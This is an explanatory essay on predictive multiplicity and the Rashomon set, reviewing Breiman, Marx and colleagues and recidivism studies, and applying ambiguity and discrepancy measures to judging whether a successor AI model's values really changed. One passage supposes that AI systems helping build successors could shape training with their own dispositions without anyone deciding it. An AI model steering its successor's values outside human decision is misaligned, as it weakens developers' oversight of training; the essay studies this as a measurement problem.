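# Predictive multiplicity, the Rashomon set and the comparison of values between AI models

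## Equally good models and the question of changed values

Predictive multiplicity occurs when equally good models give conflicting answers to the same case. Statisticians and fairness researchers call the full set of equally good models the Rashomon set, meaning all models of a given kind that perform within a stated tolerance of a baseline model. The usual examples come from lending, bail and medicine, where two equally accurate models can make different predictions about the same person. AI systems that answer questions and carry out tasks can also differ in this way, and they may differ in what they favour, permit or refuse.

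Suppose a company plans to replace one model, the predecessor, with a new one, the successor. Testers ask both models many times whether an assistant may read an employee's private messages to find out who leaked a document. The predecessor approves in 40% of its answers and the successor in 50%. The predecessor was trained only once, so nobody knows how much its figure would have changed if the developers had repeated the same training. If repeat runs would have given anything from 30% to 55%, the successor's 50% is within the range that retraining the predecessor could produce. If they would all have given between 39% and 41%, something in the way the company made the new model has probably changed its answers.

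With 100 answers from each model, sampling alone gives the 10-point gap a standard error of 7 points, so the gap could be due to chance. With 10,000 answers from each, the standard error drops to 0.7 points, and the testers can be confident that these two models differ. They still cannot tell whether anything the developers did caused the difference. To find out, they need to know how much models differ when the developers change nothing, and the question is whether the Rashomon set can supply that comparison.

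### What a training run fixes and what it leaves to chance

A model of this kind is a very large collection of numbers, called weights, that determine its output for a given input. A training run sets these weights. Software picks starting weights at random, then repeatedly passes a new batch of examples through the model, measures the error in the output, and shifts the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the error.

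The recipe is everything the developers fix about a training run: the data, the architecture (how the weights connect), the training method and the settings. A random-number generator supplies the rest, including the starting weights and the order of the examples. The seed is the number that starts the generator, so it fixes those random choices. A rerun is another training run with the same recipe but a different seed.

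Nobody picks a seed for its effects. Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi (2025), in *Systemizing Multiplicity*, sort developers' choices by how much the developers know about the consequences. Some choices are intentional, such as a penalty that makes a model fairer. Others are conventional, such as a popular architecture that a team adopts without checking whether it suits the task. The seed is their example of an arbitrary choice, one whose effect developers usually learn only by training the model and looking at the result. (Most real choices, they add, mix all of these.)

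Language models are trained in two stages. Pretraining, the long first stage, uses general text, and post-training then shapes the model's behaviour and values. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, describes the reinforcement learning that follows pretraining as the stage that teaches a model to solve science problems, write code and be a helpful, honest and harmless assistant. Developers track pretraining by its loss, which measures how well the raw model compresses text. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that this loss does not depend on post-training. Two models can therefore have identical pretraining loss and, after different post-training, give quite different answers about the employee's messages. Models are "equally good" only on a particular measure, which may not capture the property in question.

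Because training has two stages, a "rerun" can mean repeating the whole process or repeating only the post-training on the same pretrained model. The partial rerun is cheaper, but it leaves out any variation that arises in pretraining, so it may understate how much a full rerun would have changed the answers.

Two training runs of one recipe can produce different models because many settings of the weights can give about equally low error. Runs that start from different settings can end at different ones, and the order of the examples matters too, since each adjustment starts from where the previous one ended. These settings can have similar error because the training examples constrain the model mostly on inputs that resemble them. Ganesh and colleagues trace this multiplicity to two losses of information. Any process that generates data simplifies the world and treats what it leaves out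 as randomness, and developers then see only a finite sample from that process. Better data and better algorithms reduce the loss from sampling but not the randomness in the process itself. Where the examples contain little information about a question, training does little to make the runs agree on an answer. This plausibly applies to questions about what an assistant may do in an unusual situation, though only reruns can show how much the answers vary.

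The 10-point gap between the predecessor and its successor may reflect the new recipe, the new seed or both, and the predecessor is only one of the models that its own recipe could have produced. Suppose, for illustration, that scores from reruns of one recipe follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5 points. The difference between two single runs of that unchanged recipe then has a standard deviation of about 7 points (5 times the square root of 2), and roughly one pair in six differs by 10 points or more. In that case, it would be rash to conclude from the gap that the model's values had changed. If the standard deviation between reruns were 1 point instead, chance would almost never produce a gap that large.

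### Breiman's argument from *Rashomon*

The name "Rashomon" comes from the statistician Leo Breiman, whose paper *Statistical Modeling* (2001) attacked the habits of his own profession and was not about values. He estimated that 98% of statisticians started from a data model, meaning they wrote down an equation for how nature might have produced the data, fitted it, and drew their conclusions from the fitted coefficients. The remaining 2% treated nature's mechanism as unknown and used whatever algorithm predicted best, such as decision trees or neural networks. Breiman, who had spent years as a consultant before returning to the university, favored the second approach.

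In one of his arguments, Breiman used the name "Rashomon Effect" for cases where many different equations describe the same data with about the same error. The name comes from Akira Kurosawa's 1950 film *Rashomon*. In Breiman's summary, four people witness an incident in which one person dies and another is supposedly raped. In court, they all report the same facts but tell very different stories of what happened.

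Breiman's simplest example is a regression with 30 candidate variables, from which an analyst wants the best equation that uses five. There are about 140,000 ways to choose the five. The analyst usually keeps the equation with the smallest error, but many others generally have errors within 1% of the smallest. Breiman printed three possible equations. Only one variable, the eighth, appears in more than one of them, and its coefficient is −0.6 in one equation and −13.2 in another. An analyst who stopped at the first equation would tell the client that the twelfth variable matters, although the other two equations leave it out.

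When several models fit equally well but explain the data differently, a good fit is not enough reason to trust any one model's explanation. Breiman thought the standard goodness-of-fit tests were little help, because they give only a yes or no answer and, with more than a few variables, a great many models pass. In his example, a well-known university statistician had fitted a linear equation to faculty salaries, with gender and 25 other variables as predictors. The gender coefficient was significant at the 5% level, and people accepted this as strong evidence of discrimination. Without arguing that the conclusion was false, Breiman objected that the analysis had focused on the model rather than the problem, starting with whether the data could answer the question.

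Breiman criticised data modellers' claim to have found nature's mechanism. As Rudin (2025) explains in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, they could not determine which of many equally good models generated the data. Breiman still thought that data could be informative, and that accurate algorithms could yield more reliable information than data models. He suggested averaging over many competing models as one possible fix. Averaging helps with prediction, but it is less useful to a company that wants to know about the particular model it is about to deploy.

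A smaller experiment in the same paper comes closest to the question about successors. Breiman reran one recipe 100 times, training a small neural network on simple three-dimensional data with new random starting weights each time. He found 32 distinct minima, each giving a different picture of the data and all with about equal test error. He also found that removing a random 2–3% of the training data before growing a decision tree could produce a quite different tree with almost the same test error. Strictly, changing the data changes the recipe, but this experiment shows that even a small change can lead to a different model that is about as good.

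Neither experiment shows how often the models gave different answers. Breiman reported different pictures of which variables mattered, but two models can rely on different variables and still agree on nearly every case. The same caution applies to *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024), in which Rudin, Zhong and colleagues applied seven methods to a public dataset of credit histories to predict who would default on a loan. Average test accuracy ranged only from 69.7% to 73.8%. They then scrambled one variable at a time to see how much each model depended on it. Scrambling an external risk score raised the error of a set of boosted decision trees by 18% and that of an additive risk model by 1%. Scrambling a measure of revolving debt raised a logistic regression's error by 23% and left the additive model's unchanged. Because these models were built with different methods,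 the differences among them mix the effects of method and chance, which a comparison of predecessor and successor has to separate.

### From explanations to values

Here, a model's "values" are its measurable dispositions, meaning what it favours, permits or refuses in its answers and actions. If a model approves of reading the private messages in half of its answers, testers can measure that value whether or not the model has inner experience. A value question is a test prompt that measures such a disposition, and a value profile is a model's answer rates over a fixed list of these questions. The profile keeps a separate rate for each question because a successor might approve more often on one and less often on another, and an average over both would hide the change.

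Breiman worried that equally accurate models would support different accounts of the world. The corresponding worry about values is that equally capable models would act differently. If a developer chooses a model by its scores on coding and science tests, it could have chosen any other model with about the same scores, including ones with different value profiles. The developer cannot tell from the scores alone which profile its model has.

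The comparison has become more pressing because AI systems now do a growing share of the work of building their successors. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, a September 2026 post, proposes to measure that share and gives the company's own figures. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese-language report on the post, Anthropic's Claude models "led" about 26% of its AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. At that level, just below full autonomy, an AI does most of a task from high-level instructions while people supervise. Claude at least "collaborated" on more than 90% of the work, and none of the work that Anthropic measured was fully autonomous.

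Those percentages depend on a good deal of judgement. Anthropic drew about 15,000 development tasks from its internal records for July and grouped them into 542 categories at different levels of detail. Claude then investigated how people and AI carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model assigned the level of automation, so Anthropic was using its own models to help measure their contribution. On the related question of speed, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports an estimate by METR, an outside nonprofit, that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR believed that help from AI was much of the reason. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence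 METR had found most informative, so the public cannot check it.

These figures don't measure values, but they matter here because an AI that selects training examples, writes the training code or grades answers helps determine how the next model is trained. Its own dispositions could influence that training without anyone having decided that they should. Faster development also leaves less time to check for changed values between one model and the next. A company that cannot distinguish a changed value from random variation between training seeds will either raise alarms over that variation or dismiss a real change as noise.

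Ganesh and colleagues reviewed 80 papers with multiplicity as a central theme. They define multiplicity as any difference in behaviour between good models that has real-world consequences, which is broad enough to include differences in values. Most of the research is narrower. About 35% of the papers deal with conflicting predictions, and only about 24% cover forms other than predictions and explanations, such as differences in fairness or in performance on unfamiliar data. No published study seems to have applied the Rashomon set by name to the values of a successor model. Doing so would mean combining existing work, including definitions of the set, measures of disagreement and experiments with several seeds. Much of that work concerns models far smaller than language models, and even a few reruns of a language model can be expensive.

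## Which models count as equally good

To judge whether a successor's values fall within the range of equally good models, testers first need a rule for which models count. Researchers usually credit the formal rule to Fisher, Rudin and Dominici, who published it in 2019. Marx, du Pin Calmon and Ustun (2020), in *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*, give a version for models that sort people into two groups, such as those likely and unlikely to be rearrested. A model h from a class H belongs to the set if

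R(h) ≤ R(h₀) + ε

H is the collection of models under consideration, for example every linear classifier that uses the same 18 variables. R(h) is the error rate of h, the share of training examples it gets wrong. The baseline model, h₀, is the member of H with the lowest error rate, and ε is the tolerance. On one dataset the baseline had an error rate of 32.7%, so with a tolerance of one percentage point, every linear classifier with an error rate of up to 33.7% is in the set. Marx and colleagues call this the ε-level set, but most other papers call it the Rashomon set.

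The rule limits only how many errors a model makes, not which examples it gets wrong or anything else about it. It also doesn't account for how likely ordinary training is to produce a model, so a model that training would produce half the time and one it would never produce count equally as members. This matters a great deal when the question is whether a difference could be due to chance.

Analysts choose H, the baseline and the metric as well as ε. Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2022), in *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models*, allow H to be one family of models, such as decision trees of a fixed depth, or a union of several families. The union is closer to what analysts do when they try several methods and compare the results. If the baseline stays fixed, a larger H can only add members to the Rashomon set. If the baseline is the best model in H, a larger H may contain a better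 one, and some old members may then miss the stricter standard.

Another option is to fix the baseline in advance. A company replacing a model can naturally use the old model as its baseline, but how a single trained model behaves depends partly on its random seed. In *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability*, Banerjee, Marrinan and Sarwate (2026) use the average prediction over the Rashomon set as their baseline. They found that fairly small groups of models could approximate this average closely enough for their purpose of deciding when to send a case to a human expert.

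The choice of metric also affects which models belong to the Rashomon set. Developers often train on a stand-in for the error rate that is easier to minimise, and Marx and colleagues warn that a set based on the stand-in can understate or overstate how much the models' predictions conflict. Exponential loss is an extreme case because it penalises confident mistakes very heavily. Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023) point out in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* that a single misclassified outlier could essentially determine the set under this loss.

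### Choosing the tolerance

Models can tie exactly, so the set may have several members even when ε is zero. Marx and colleagues still recommend a positive tolerance, because a model that does slightly worse on the training data may do better on new cases. They would make ε large enough that the set probably includes the model that will perform best in use. To choose that value, an analyst can compute a confidence interval for performance on new data, for instance by repeatedly fitting the model on part of the data and testing it on the rest. They also calculated their results for every possible ε, so readers can see how much the conclusions depend on it.

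*On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) uses a related method, setting the cut-off by raising the second model's error rate until its confidence interval no longer overlaps the first model's. The cut-off depends on the first model's error rate, the number of test cases and the confidence level. For a neural network with 5.1% error on a breast dataset's validation data, it was 21.8%. A model with about four times as many errors would therefore still count as equally good. The paper acknowledges that checking for overlap is conservative and can miss small but real differences.

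The same calculation for a language model depends heavily on the size of the test. Suppose the predecessor answers 80% of 1,000 questions correctly. Its 95% confidence interval is about 2.5 points either way, and a rival's interval falls entirely below that range only if the rival scores below about 75%. With 10,000 questions, the cut-off rises to roughly 78.4%. A company could therefore make almost any two models count as "equally good" by testing them on too few questions. For release decisions, it seems better to start from how much capability the company is willing to give up, and then use enough questions to detect a loss of that size.

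### Several standards at once

Nobody releases a language model on the strength of one score. Ganesh and colleagues criticise most earlier definitions for fixing one class of models and one dataset, and for judging performance by loss alone. In their version, two models h₁ and h₂ belong to the same Rashomon set if

δᵢ(h₁, h₂) ≤ εᵢ for every metric i

where δᵢ is the difference between the models on metric i and εᵢ is the tolerance for that metric. One metric might be accuracy, another a measure of fairness.

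With a fixed baseline, adding a metric cannot enlarge the set, because a model must meet all the old conditions and one more. Some models usually fail the new condition, so the set shrinks, though often not to a single model. Marx and colleagues took linear classifiers within 1% of the best accuracy, added a criterion of similar accuracy across ethnic groups, and still found 102 models within 1% of the best on that criterion. As the set shrinks, the largest disagreement with the baseline cannot rise, but the average disagreement can, since the models that drop out may be the ones that agreed with the baseline.

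The pairwise form still needs a baseline. With a one-point tolerance, a model that scores 81 matches both one that scores 80 and one that scores 82, but those two don't match each other. Unless testers name one model to compare the others with, a series of small steps could link two quite different models.

Requiring a model to do well on average across the metrics is also weaker than requiring it to do well on each one. *Rashomon Sets and Model Multiplicity in Federated Learning* (Heilmann, Corbucci and Cerrato, 2026) studies models that several parties, such as hospitals or banks, train together without sharing their data. A model can qualify on the average over all parties and still fail at one of them. The paper therefore defines one set for models that qualify on the average, one for models that qualify at a given share of the parties, and a separate set for each party. A language model's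 release tests raise the same problem, because a gain in coding could hide a loss in honesty if the company looked only at the average.

If testers use a value question as one of the metrics that decide membership in the set, all members will give similar answers to it by construction. To learn how much a value varies among capable models, testers have to leave that question out of the membership rule. They can add it as a requirement later if the value varies more than they can accept.

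### How large the set is, and why noise enlarges it

Semenova, Rudin and Parr measured the size of the Rashomon set by the Rashomon ratio, the fraction of the class H that lies in the set. They estimated the ratio for decision trees seven levels deep on 38 public datasets, using a tolerance of 5 percentage points and sampling 250,000 trees on each split of the data. They describe ratios of around 10⁻³⁷ percent as large and ratios of 10⁻⁴⁰ percent or less as small.

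Even the "large" fractions are tiny because almost all models in the class are useless. A tree of that depth has 128 leaves, each with one of two labels, so a single tree can be labeled in 2¹²⁸ ways. On a dataset about credit cards, the estimated ratio was 2.94 × 10⁻³⁷ percent, which is almost exactly 1 in 2¹²⁸. Apparently, nearly any way of splitting those data was good enough if the leaves had the right labels. These numbers can't be carried over to language models because the ratio depends so heavily on how one describes the class.

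On datasets where the ratio was large, five standard methods, from logistic regression to boosted trees, came within about 5 points of one another in accuracy. But all five also did well on some datasets where the ratio was small, so similar scores from different methods suggest that the set is large but don't prove it.

The set's size also grows very rapidly with the tolerance, ε. According to a theorem in *Be Intentional About Fairness!* (2025), if ε is small enough, the average accuracy of the set's members approaches the best achievable accuracy minus ε as the dataset grows. Nearly all the members are then about as inaccurate as the tolerance allows. A developer who trains for the highest accuracy is unlikely to get a typical member, so the typical member's values may be a poor guide to how that developer's model will behave.

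Noise in the outcomes tends to enlarge the set. Whether someone commits another crime after leaving prison, for example, depends partly on events that no dataset records. In the simplest case, a fraction ρ of the labels flips at random. A model with error rate L on clean data then has an expected error rate of ρ + (1 − 2ρ)L, so the gap between any two models shrinks by a factor of 1 − 2ρ. If a quarter of the labels flip, a model that was two points worse than the best is now only one point worse, and falls within a one-point tolerance. Semenova and colleagues proved in 2022 that random flips cannot shrink the set in expectation. They added that the set may stay the same if no additional models fall within the tolerance.

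In their 2023 paper, Semenova and colleagues tested this on 12 datasets. They flipped up to 25% of the labels, repeated each noise level 25 times, and counted the good decision trees of depth four. On average, the count rose with the noise. They also describe an indirect effect, in which noise changes the analyst's choice of model class. Noise makes a model's measured error more variable, so models do worse on new data than on their training data. Analysts notice this and switch to a simpler class, where a larger fraction of the models is good. Across 19 datasets, that fraction fell as the models became more complex. Semenova and colleagues proved a version of the result for one kind of linear regression, but say that the general link between noise and the size of the Rashomon set rests mostly on experiments.

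The Rashomon set can also be large because the task is easy. Rudin and colleagues give the example of handwritten digits, which almost any method can tell apart. But the set can be tiny if a complicated rule determines every label without randomness.

Training data on value questions are probably noisy too, because people often disagree about the answers. The arithmetic may also apply to these data, but that is a conjecture, since the experiments above used small models and ordinary classification data.

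### Models that training actually reaches

Marx and colleagues could search the whole set because they used linear models, for which exact methods exist. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) notes that listing every member is generally intractable. Researchers usually retrain many times instead and keep the models that qualify for the set.

On data about the rearrest of 5,380 people, Marx and colleagues found that 44% of the people received a conflicting prediction from at least one linear classifier within one point of the baseline. The most different classifier changed 17% of the predictions. When they fitted 1,100 models in a more ordinary way, using logistic regression and varying the settings that keep its coefficients small, the figures were only 10% and 7%. Finding little conflict among retrained models therefore doesn't show that all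 good models agree.

Training can also fail to find a model in the Rashomon set. Rudin and colleagues report that CART, a decision-tree method from the 1980s, rarely produces a tree good enough to be in the set, even after many runs on different subsamples of the data.

In *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026) looked only at the good models that training reaches, which they call the empirical Rashomon set. They trained groups of 100 neural networks on five datasets, varying one source of randomness at a time: the starting weights, the order of the examples, or dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training. In another group they varied everything at once. New starting weights often spread the networks' accuracy more widely, so fewer of them stayed within the tolerance. The networks in these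 smaller sets often disagreed with one another more than those in the larger sets, so the number of good models is a poor guide to how much their answers vary.

If a model in the full set has alarming values, then good performance is compatible with those values, even if no developer would train that model. Reruns show how often a particular training recipe leads to particular values.

### When the successor is better than the baseline

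A successor is usually supposed to outperform its predecessor, but the definitions above can exclude it for doing so. If h₀ is the best model in H, a successor with a lower error rate must lie outside H, perhaps because it has a new architecture. Ganesh and colleagues' definition doesn't require a common class, but their example for accuracy uses the absolute difference between two models' accuracies, so a successor that improves by more than ε falls outside its predecessor's set.

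*Predictive Churn with the Set of Good Models* (Watson-Daniels, du Pin Calmon and colleagues, 2024) handles updates by defining one set around a baseline for the old data and another around a baseline for the new data. It studies churn, the share of cases in which the old and new models give different answers. The same rise in accuracy, say from 90% to 91%, can involve little churn or a lot. If the new model corrects one error in every hundred cases and changes nothing else, churn is 1%. If it corrects all ten of the old errors and makes nine new ones, churn is 19%.

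They also prove an upper limit on a smoothed form of the expected churn between any model in the old set and any model in the new one. The limit is 2ε, for the slack in the two sets, plus a term for how much changing one training example can alter the model's output. The proof assumes that the old and new data are random samples from the same source. A company that rewrites its post-training data to change a model's behaviour deliberately breaks that assumption, so it has little reason to rely on the limit.

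For successor models, a more workable rule keeps the several metrics but sets only a minimum score on each. The company lists the capability and safety tests that a model must pass before release, and sets each minimum at the predecessor's score minus a tolerance. Any model that meets all the minimums belongs to the set, regardless of its architecture or how far it exceeds them, so the set can include both the predecessor and a stronger successor.

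### Three reference sets

That rule settles which models pass, but a successor's values can be compared with three different groups of models.

Developers can rerun the predecessor's training recipe to see whether the successor differs from it by more than chance, which helps them decide whether to raise an alarm. If the successor falls well outside the spread of the reruns, they should look for the change in the recipe that caused the difference. This comparison requires the old data and code, and it can't show whether the new answers are worse.

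Rerunning the successor's training recipe with different random seeds shows whether its answers come from the new recipe or from chance in a single run, so this is the comparison to use when choosing a remedy. If all the reruns behave alike, another seed won't help, and anyone who dislikes the new values will have to change the recipe. If the reruns differ widely, the company can choose among them, but it should not expect the next run to have the same values.

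The third group is every model that passes the same capability and safety tests, whatever its training recipe. This group matters to people who design or rely on release tests, such as a safety team or an outside auditor, because they need to know whether passing the tests determines a model's values at all. Nobody can list every model in the group, but two passing models that give opposite answers to a question are enough to prove that the tests don't determine the answer.(Failing to find such a pair proves much less, as Marx and colleagues' 1,100 models illustrate.)

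The successor approves of reading the employee's messages in 50% of its answers, compared with 40% for the predecessor. Suppose that reruns of the predecessor's recipe give between 38% and 42%, reruns of the successor's recipe give between 48% and 53%, and models from other recipes that pass the tests range from 10% to 85%. The successor is clearly outside the range of its predecessor's reruns, so the new recipe has probably changed the answer. It is within the range of its own reruns, so retraining with another seed would not bring the old answer back. It is also well within the range of passing models, but only because the tests hardly constrain this answer. A manager who made only the last comparison could truthfully report that the successor was inside the Rashomon set, and readers of that report would not learn that its values had changed.

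If the successor's own reruns had instead given between 39% and 43%, the 50% would suggest an unusual run, and the company could release one of the reruns without changing the recipe. The successor would still be outside the range of its predecessor's reruns and inside the range of passing models, so the company could not have used either comparison to choose a remedy.

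## Ambiguity and discrepancy

Once testers have a rule for which models count as equally good, they can count how often those models contradict the baseline. Marx and colleagues proposed two ways of counting. Ambiguity is the share of cases on which at least one member of the Rashomon set contradicts the baseline. Discrepancy is the largest share of cases on which any single member contradicts it. With n cases, the formulas are

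ambiguity = (1/n) Σᵢ maxₕ 1[h(xᵢ) ≠ h₀(xᵢ)]

discrepancy = maxₕ (1/n) Σᵢ 1[h(xᵢ) ≠ h₀(xᵢ)]

Here xᵢ is the i-th case and h₀ is the baseline. The term 1[h(xᵢ) ≠ h₀(xᵢ)] equals 1 if model h and the baseline answer that case differently, and 0 if they agree. The maximum runs over every model h in the set.

The two formulas apply the same operations in a different order. Ambiguity takes the maximum first, so a case counts if any member differs from the baseline on it, and then averages over the cases. Discrepancy averages first, which gives each member one score, and then takes the highest. Ambiguity is never smaller than discrepancy, because every case on which the highest-scoring member differs from the baseline also counts towards ambiguity.

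Ambiguity can be far larger than discrepancy. Suppose that each of 1,000 models differs from the baseline on one of the same 1,000 cases, and that the case is different for each model. Discrepancy is then 0.1% and ambiguity is 100%. Replacing the baseline with any one of these models would change only one answer, but every answer depends on which model the company picks.

Marx and colleagues interpret ambiguity as the number of people whose predictions depend on the choice of model. They think these people should have a say in that choice and be able to contest the result. Discrepancy is the largest number of predictions that could change if another model in the set replaced the current one, so it matters more to whoever makes the replacement. A company deploys one successor at a time, so discrepancy better measures how different that successor could be. Ambiguity is more useful for judging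 the release tests, because it counts the answers that can still differ between models that pass them.

### Four classifiers and 100 cases

Marx and colleagues illustrate both measures with 100 cases in four groups of 25. Each case has two features (recorded facts), each either present or absent. The correct answer is "yes" if exactly one feature is present.

No linear classifier can classify all four groups correctly. A linear classifier adds up the weights of the features present and outputs "yes" if the total passes a threshold. To output "no" when neither feature is present, the threshold must be above zero. If each feature alone takes the total past that threshold, the two together must also pass it, so the classifier wrongly outputs "yes" for the last group. It must get at least one group wrong, and there are four ways to get exactly one wrong.

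| Features present | Correct answer | Classifier A | Classifier B | Classifier C | Classifier D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | no | no | no | no | **yes** |
| Second only | yes | yes | yes | **no** | yes |
| First only | yes | yes | **no** | yes | yes |
| Both | no | **yes** | no | no | no |

The bold answers are wrong. Each classifier makes 25 errors, so all four belong to the Rashomon set even with a tolerance of zero. Any two of them differ on 50 cases, the 25 that one gets wrong and the 25 that the other gets wrong, so discrepancy is 50%. Ambiguity is 100% because, whichever classifier is the baseline, in every group at least one other classifier contradicts it.

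Classifier A labels 75 cases "yes" and B only 25, so they must disagree on at least 50, whichever cases they get wrong. *Multi-Target Multiplicity* (2023) warns that high ambiguity may simply reflect models that label cases "yes" at very different rates. For settings such as a programme with a fixed number of places, it proposes comparing models that select the same number of people. Doing so here would not remove all the conflict, since B and C both label 25 cases "yes" and still disagree on 50.

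Testers who compare models' values can run into the same problem. If one model is consistently more permissive than another, that single difference may account for a large discrepancy between them.

### How accuracy limits disagreement

If two models disagree about a case that has one correct answer, at least one of them is wrong. The share of cases on which they disagree therefore can't exceed the sum of their error rates. The baseline's error rate is R(h₀), and a member of the set has an error rate of at most R(h₀) + ε, so

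discrepancy ≤ 2R(h₀) + ε

Marx and colleagues prove this with the triangle inequality. They treat the correct answers, the baseline's answers and the other model's answers as three points, and define the distance between two points as the number of answers that differ. The distance between the two models can't be greater than the sum of their distances from the correct answers.

In the example, the error rate is 25% and the tolerance is zero, which gives a ceiling of 50%. The classifiers reach this ceiling because no two of them get the same case wrong. The ceiling applies only to discrepancy, so ambiguity in the same example can be, and is, twice as high.

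When only two answers are possible, we can calculate the disagreement between two models exactly as well as set a limit on it. If both models are wrong on a case, they must have given the same answer, so they disagree only when exactly one of them is wrong. Their rate of disagreement is therefore the sum of their error rates minus twice the share of cases that both get wrong. Two models that each have a 30% error rate can disagree on 0% to 60% of cases, depending on how much their errors overlap.

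Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues (2026) point out in *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* that as long as a model makes errors, another model could in principle make the same number of errors about different people. They conclude that multiplicity is usually not the developer's fault. An inaccurate baseline leaves more room for multiplicity, so Marx and colleagues recommend measuring ambiguity and discrepancy against the best baseline available.

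The two models don't have to be trained the same way, so the argument also applies when one is an update of the other. The 19% churn in the previous section's example was the sum of the old and new models' error rates.

Watson-Daniels and colleagues found that the test cases on which equally good models disagreed often included most of the cases whose predictions changed after an update. A developer could therefore use disagreement among current models to find the predictions that the next update is most likely to change. The experiments used ordinary classification data, so they don't show whether the same holds for value questions.

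### Computing the two measures

Marx and colleagues search the Rashomon set for particular models rather than listing all of it. To measure discrepancy, they look for the linear classifier that agrees with the baseline on the fewest cases while staying within the permitted error rate. This takes one search for each error tolerance, and each search can start from the answer to the previous one.

Computing ambiguity requires a separate search for every case. The program finds the most accurate classifier that contradicts the baseline on that case. If its error rate is within the tolerance, the case is ambiguous. Otherwise, no classifier in the set contradicts the baseline there. The data on 5,380 people required roughly 4,300 searches, one for each person in the four-fifths used for training. The same searches give the ambiguity at every tolerance, since changing the tolerance only changes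 how many of the classifiers found qualify.

Both searches use integer programming, a method for optimising over yes-or-no choices, such as whether two models agree about a given person. The solver tracks the best classifier found so far and a limit that no classifier could beat. If the best classifier reaches that limit, the answer is exact. If time runs out first, the solver still gives a range that must contain the true value. Marx and colleagues allowed up to six hours to fit the baseline and up to six more to compute each measure.

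Ali, Lahoti and Gummadi (2021), in *Accounting for Model Uncertainty in Algorithmic Discrimination*, tried the exact searches on two real datasets and had no results after several hours. They replaced the error count with a smoother penalty that is quicker to minimise. On artificial data, these approximate searches found about as much disagreement as the exact ones and were up to 10,000 times faster.

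Ambiguity needs its own search because looking for the single most different model misses many cases that some other model would decide differently. In their results on 5,287 criminal defendants, models found by that search conflicted on 12% of the cases, while models found by searching case by case conflicted on 50%, with the same one-point tolerance.

### Disagreement about who will reoffend

Marx and colleagues applied their method to eight datasets about people in the American criminal justice system. Most recorded whether a person was rearrested, and one recorded whether defendants failed to appear in court. They repeated cases with the rarer outcome until the two outcomes were equally common, so guessing would give an error rate of 50%. The best linear classifiers had error rates between 31% and 38%.

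With a tolerance of one percentage point, ambiguity ranged from 4% to 53% across the datasets. The accuracy bound could not be used to predict this wide range, because it depends only on the baseline's error rate and the tolerance. Its upper limit on discrepancy was between 63% and 76% for every dataset.

Their main example uses records from COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores defendants' risk of reoffending. As the previous section reported, discrepancy on these data was 17% and ambiguity 44%. The discrepancy was far below the bound of about 66% because the classifiers made many of the same errors. The baseline misclassified 32.7% of the people, the classifier that disagreed with it most misclassified 33.6%, and the two disagreed on 16.8%. Both were therefore wrong about the same quarter of the people, and each misclassified another 8% or 9% that the other got right. Many people were apparently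 hard to predict for any linear classifier with these 18 features.

The two classifiers also disagreed about 15% of the people in the fifth of the data that Marx and colleagues had held out from training. For one person who the baseline classifier predicted would be rearrested, their search found another classifier that predicted the opposite and had the same training and test error to within a tenth of a percentage point.

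An overall figure can hide large differences in ambiguity between groups. In the COMPAS data on rearrest for violent crime, ambiguity was 72.9% for African-American people and 37.2% for white people, so the choice between equally accurate models could change the prediction for almost twice as large a share of African-American people.

Discrepancy has the same weakness, and Yang and Wang (2026), in *Benchmark Illusion*, show how much it can matter. They simulated a study of a new drug in which software identifies bad reactions from patients' records. Two programs were 93.6% and 93.8% accurate, so they could disagree about at most 12.6% of the patients. But one mostly missed reactions among patients who took the drug, and the other mostly missed them among patients who didn't. The true effect of the drug was 1.0 on the study's scale, but the first program's results gave an estimate of 0.37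 and the second's gave 1.43. A third program, with only 85% accuracy but purely random errors, gave 0.62, which was closer to the true effect than either of the others.

A successor model that contradicts its predecessor on only 5% of a list of value questions might still have changed a great deal. If the questions they disagree on all concern spying on employees, the successor has a different policy on that subject, and the low overall discrepancy would be misleading.

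### A study that found more agreement

*Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, by Singh and Castillo, found that equally good models conflicted about a smaller share of people than in the COMPAS results. It studied RisCanvi, which has helped staff in Catalan prisons to assess inmates since 2009. The researchers assembled records of 17,542 releases between 2010 and 2019, with 43 features for each. They counted a person as having reoffended if a new crime within five years led to another prison sentence that the person began to serve.

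They built simple scoring systems, which add whole-number points for each risk factor and compare the total with a threshold. A worse value on a factor could never lower a person's score. Starting from each of ten initial models, they used a solver to find scoring systems whose error was within one percentage point of the initial model's and whose error rates were similar across groups defined by age, sex and nationality. This produced 78 models.

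On average, two randomly chosen models from the pool made the same prediction for 91% of the people released in 2019. All 78 models agreed on nearly 70% of the people. Like Breiman's equations, the models offered different explanations, because they gave quite different numbers of points to the same factors, but their predictions mostly matched. They disagreed mainly about people whose scores were close to the threshold.

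Singh and Castillo compare this agreement with a worst-case guarantee of their own. If r of K models are wrong about a person, r × (K − r) pairs of models disagree about that person. For a given average error rate, disagreement is greatest when the errors are spread as evenly as possible over the people. With 78 models and an average error rate of 35%, about that of their basic scoring systems on the 2019 releases, the guaranteed agreement would be only about 54%. The pool did much better because its models tended to be wrong about the same people. (The four classifiers in the table do as badly as the guarantee allows.)

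They suggest that the additional requirements may have helped, since every model had to treat risk factors sensibly and keep error rates similar across groups, whereas earlier studies restricted only the error rate. That is plausible, but part of the contrast with COMPAS comes from the choice of measure. The 91% is the average agreement between pairs of models, which means an average disagreement of 9%, while the 17% on COMPAS is a maximum disagreement. If nearly 70% of the people received a unanimous prediction, slightly more than 30% did not, and this is the pool's ambiguity regardless of which of the 78 models is the baseline. It is much closer to the 44% on COMPAS than one might expect from comparing 9% with 17%.

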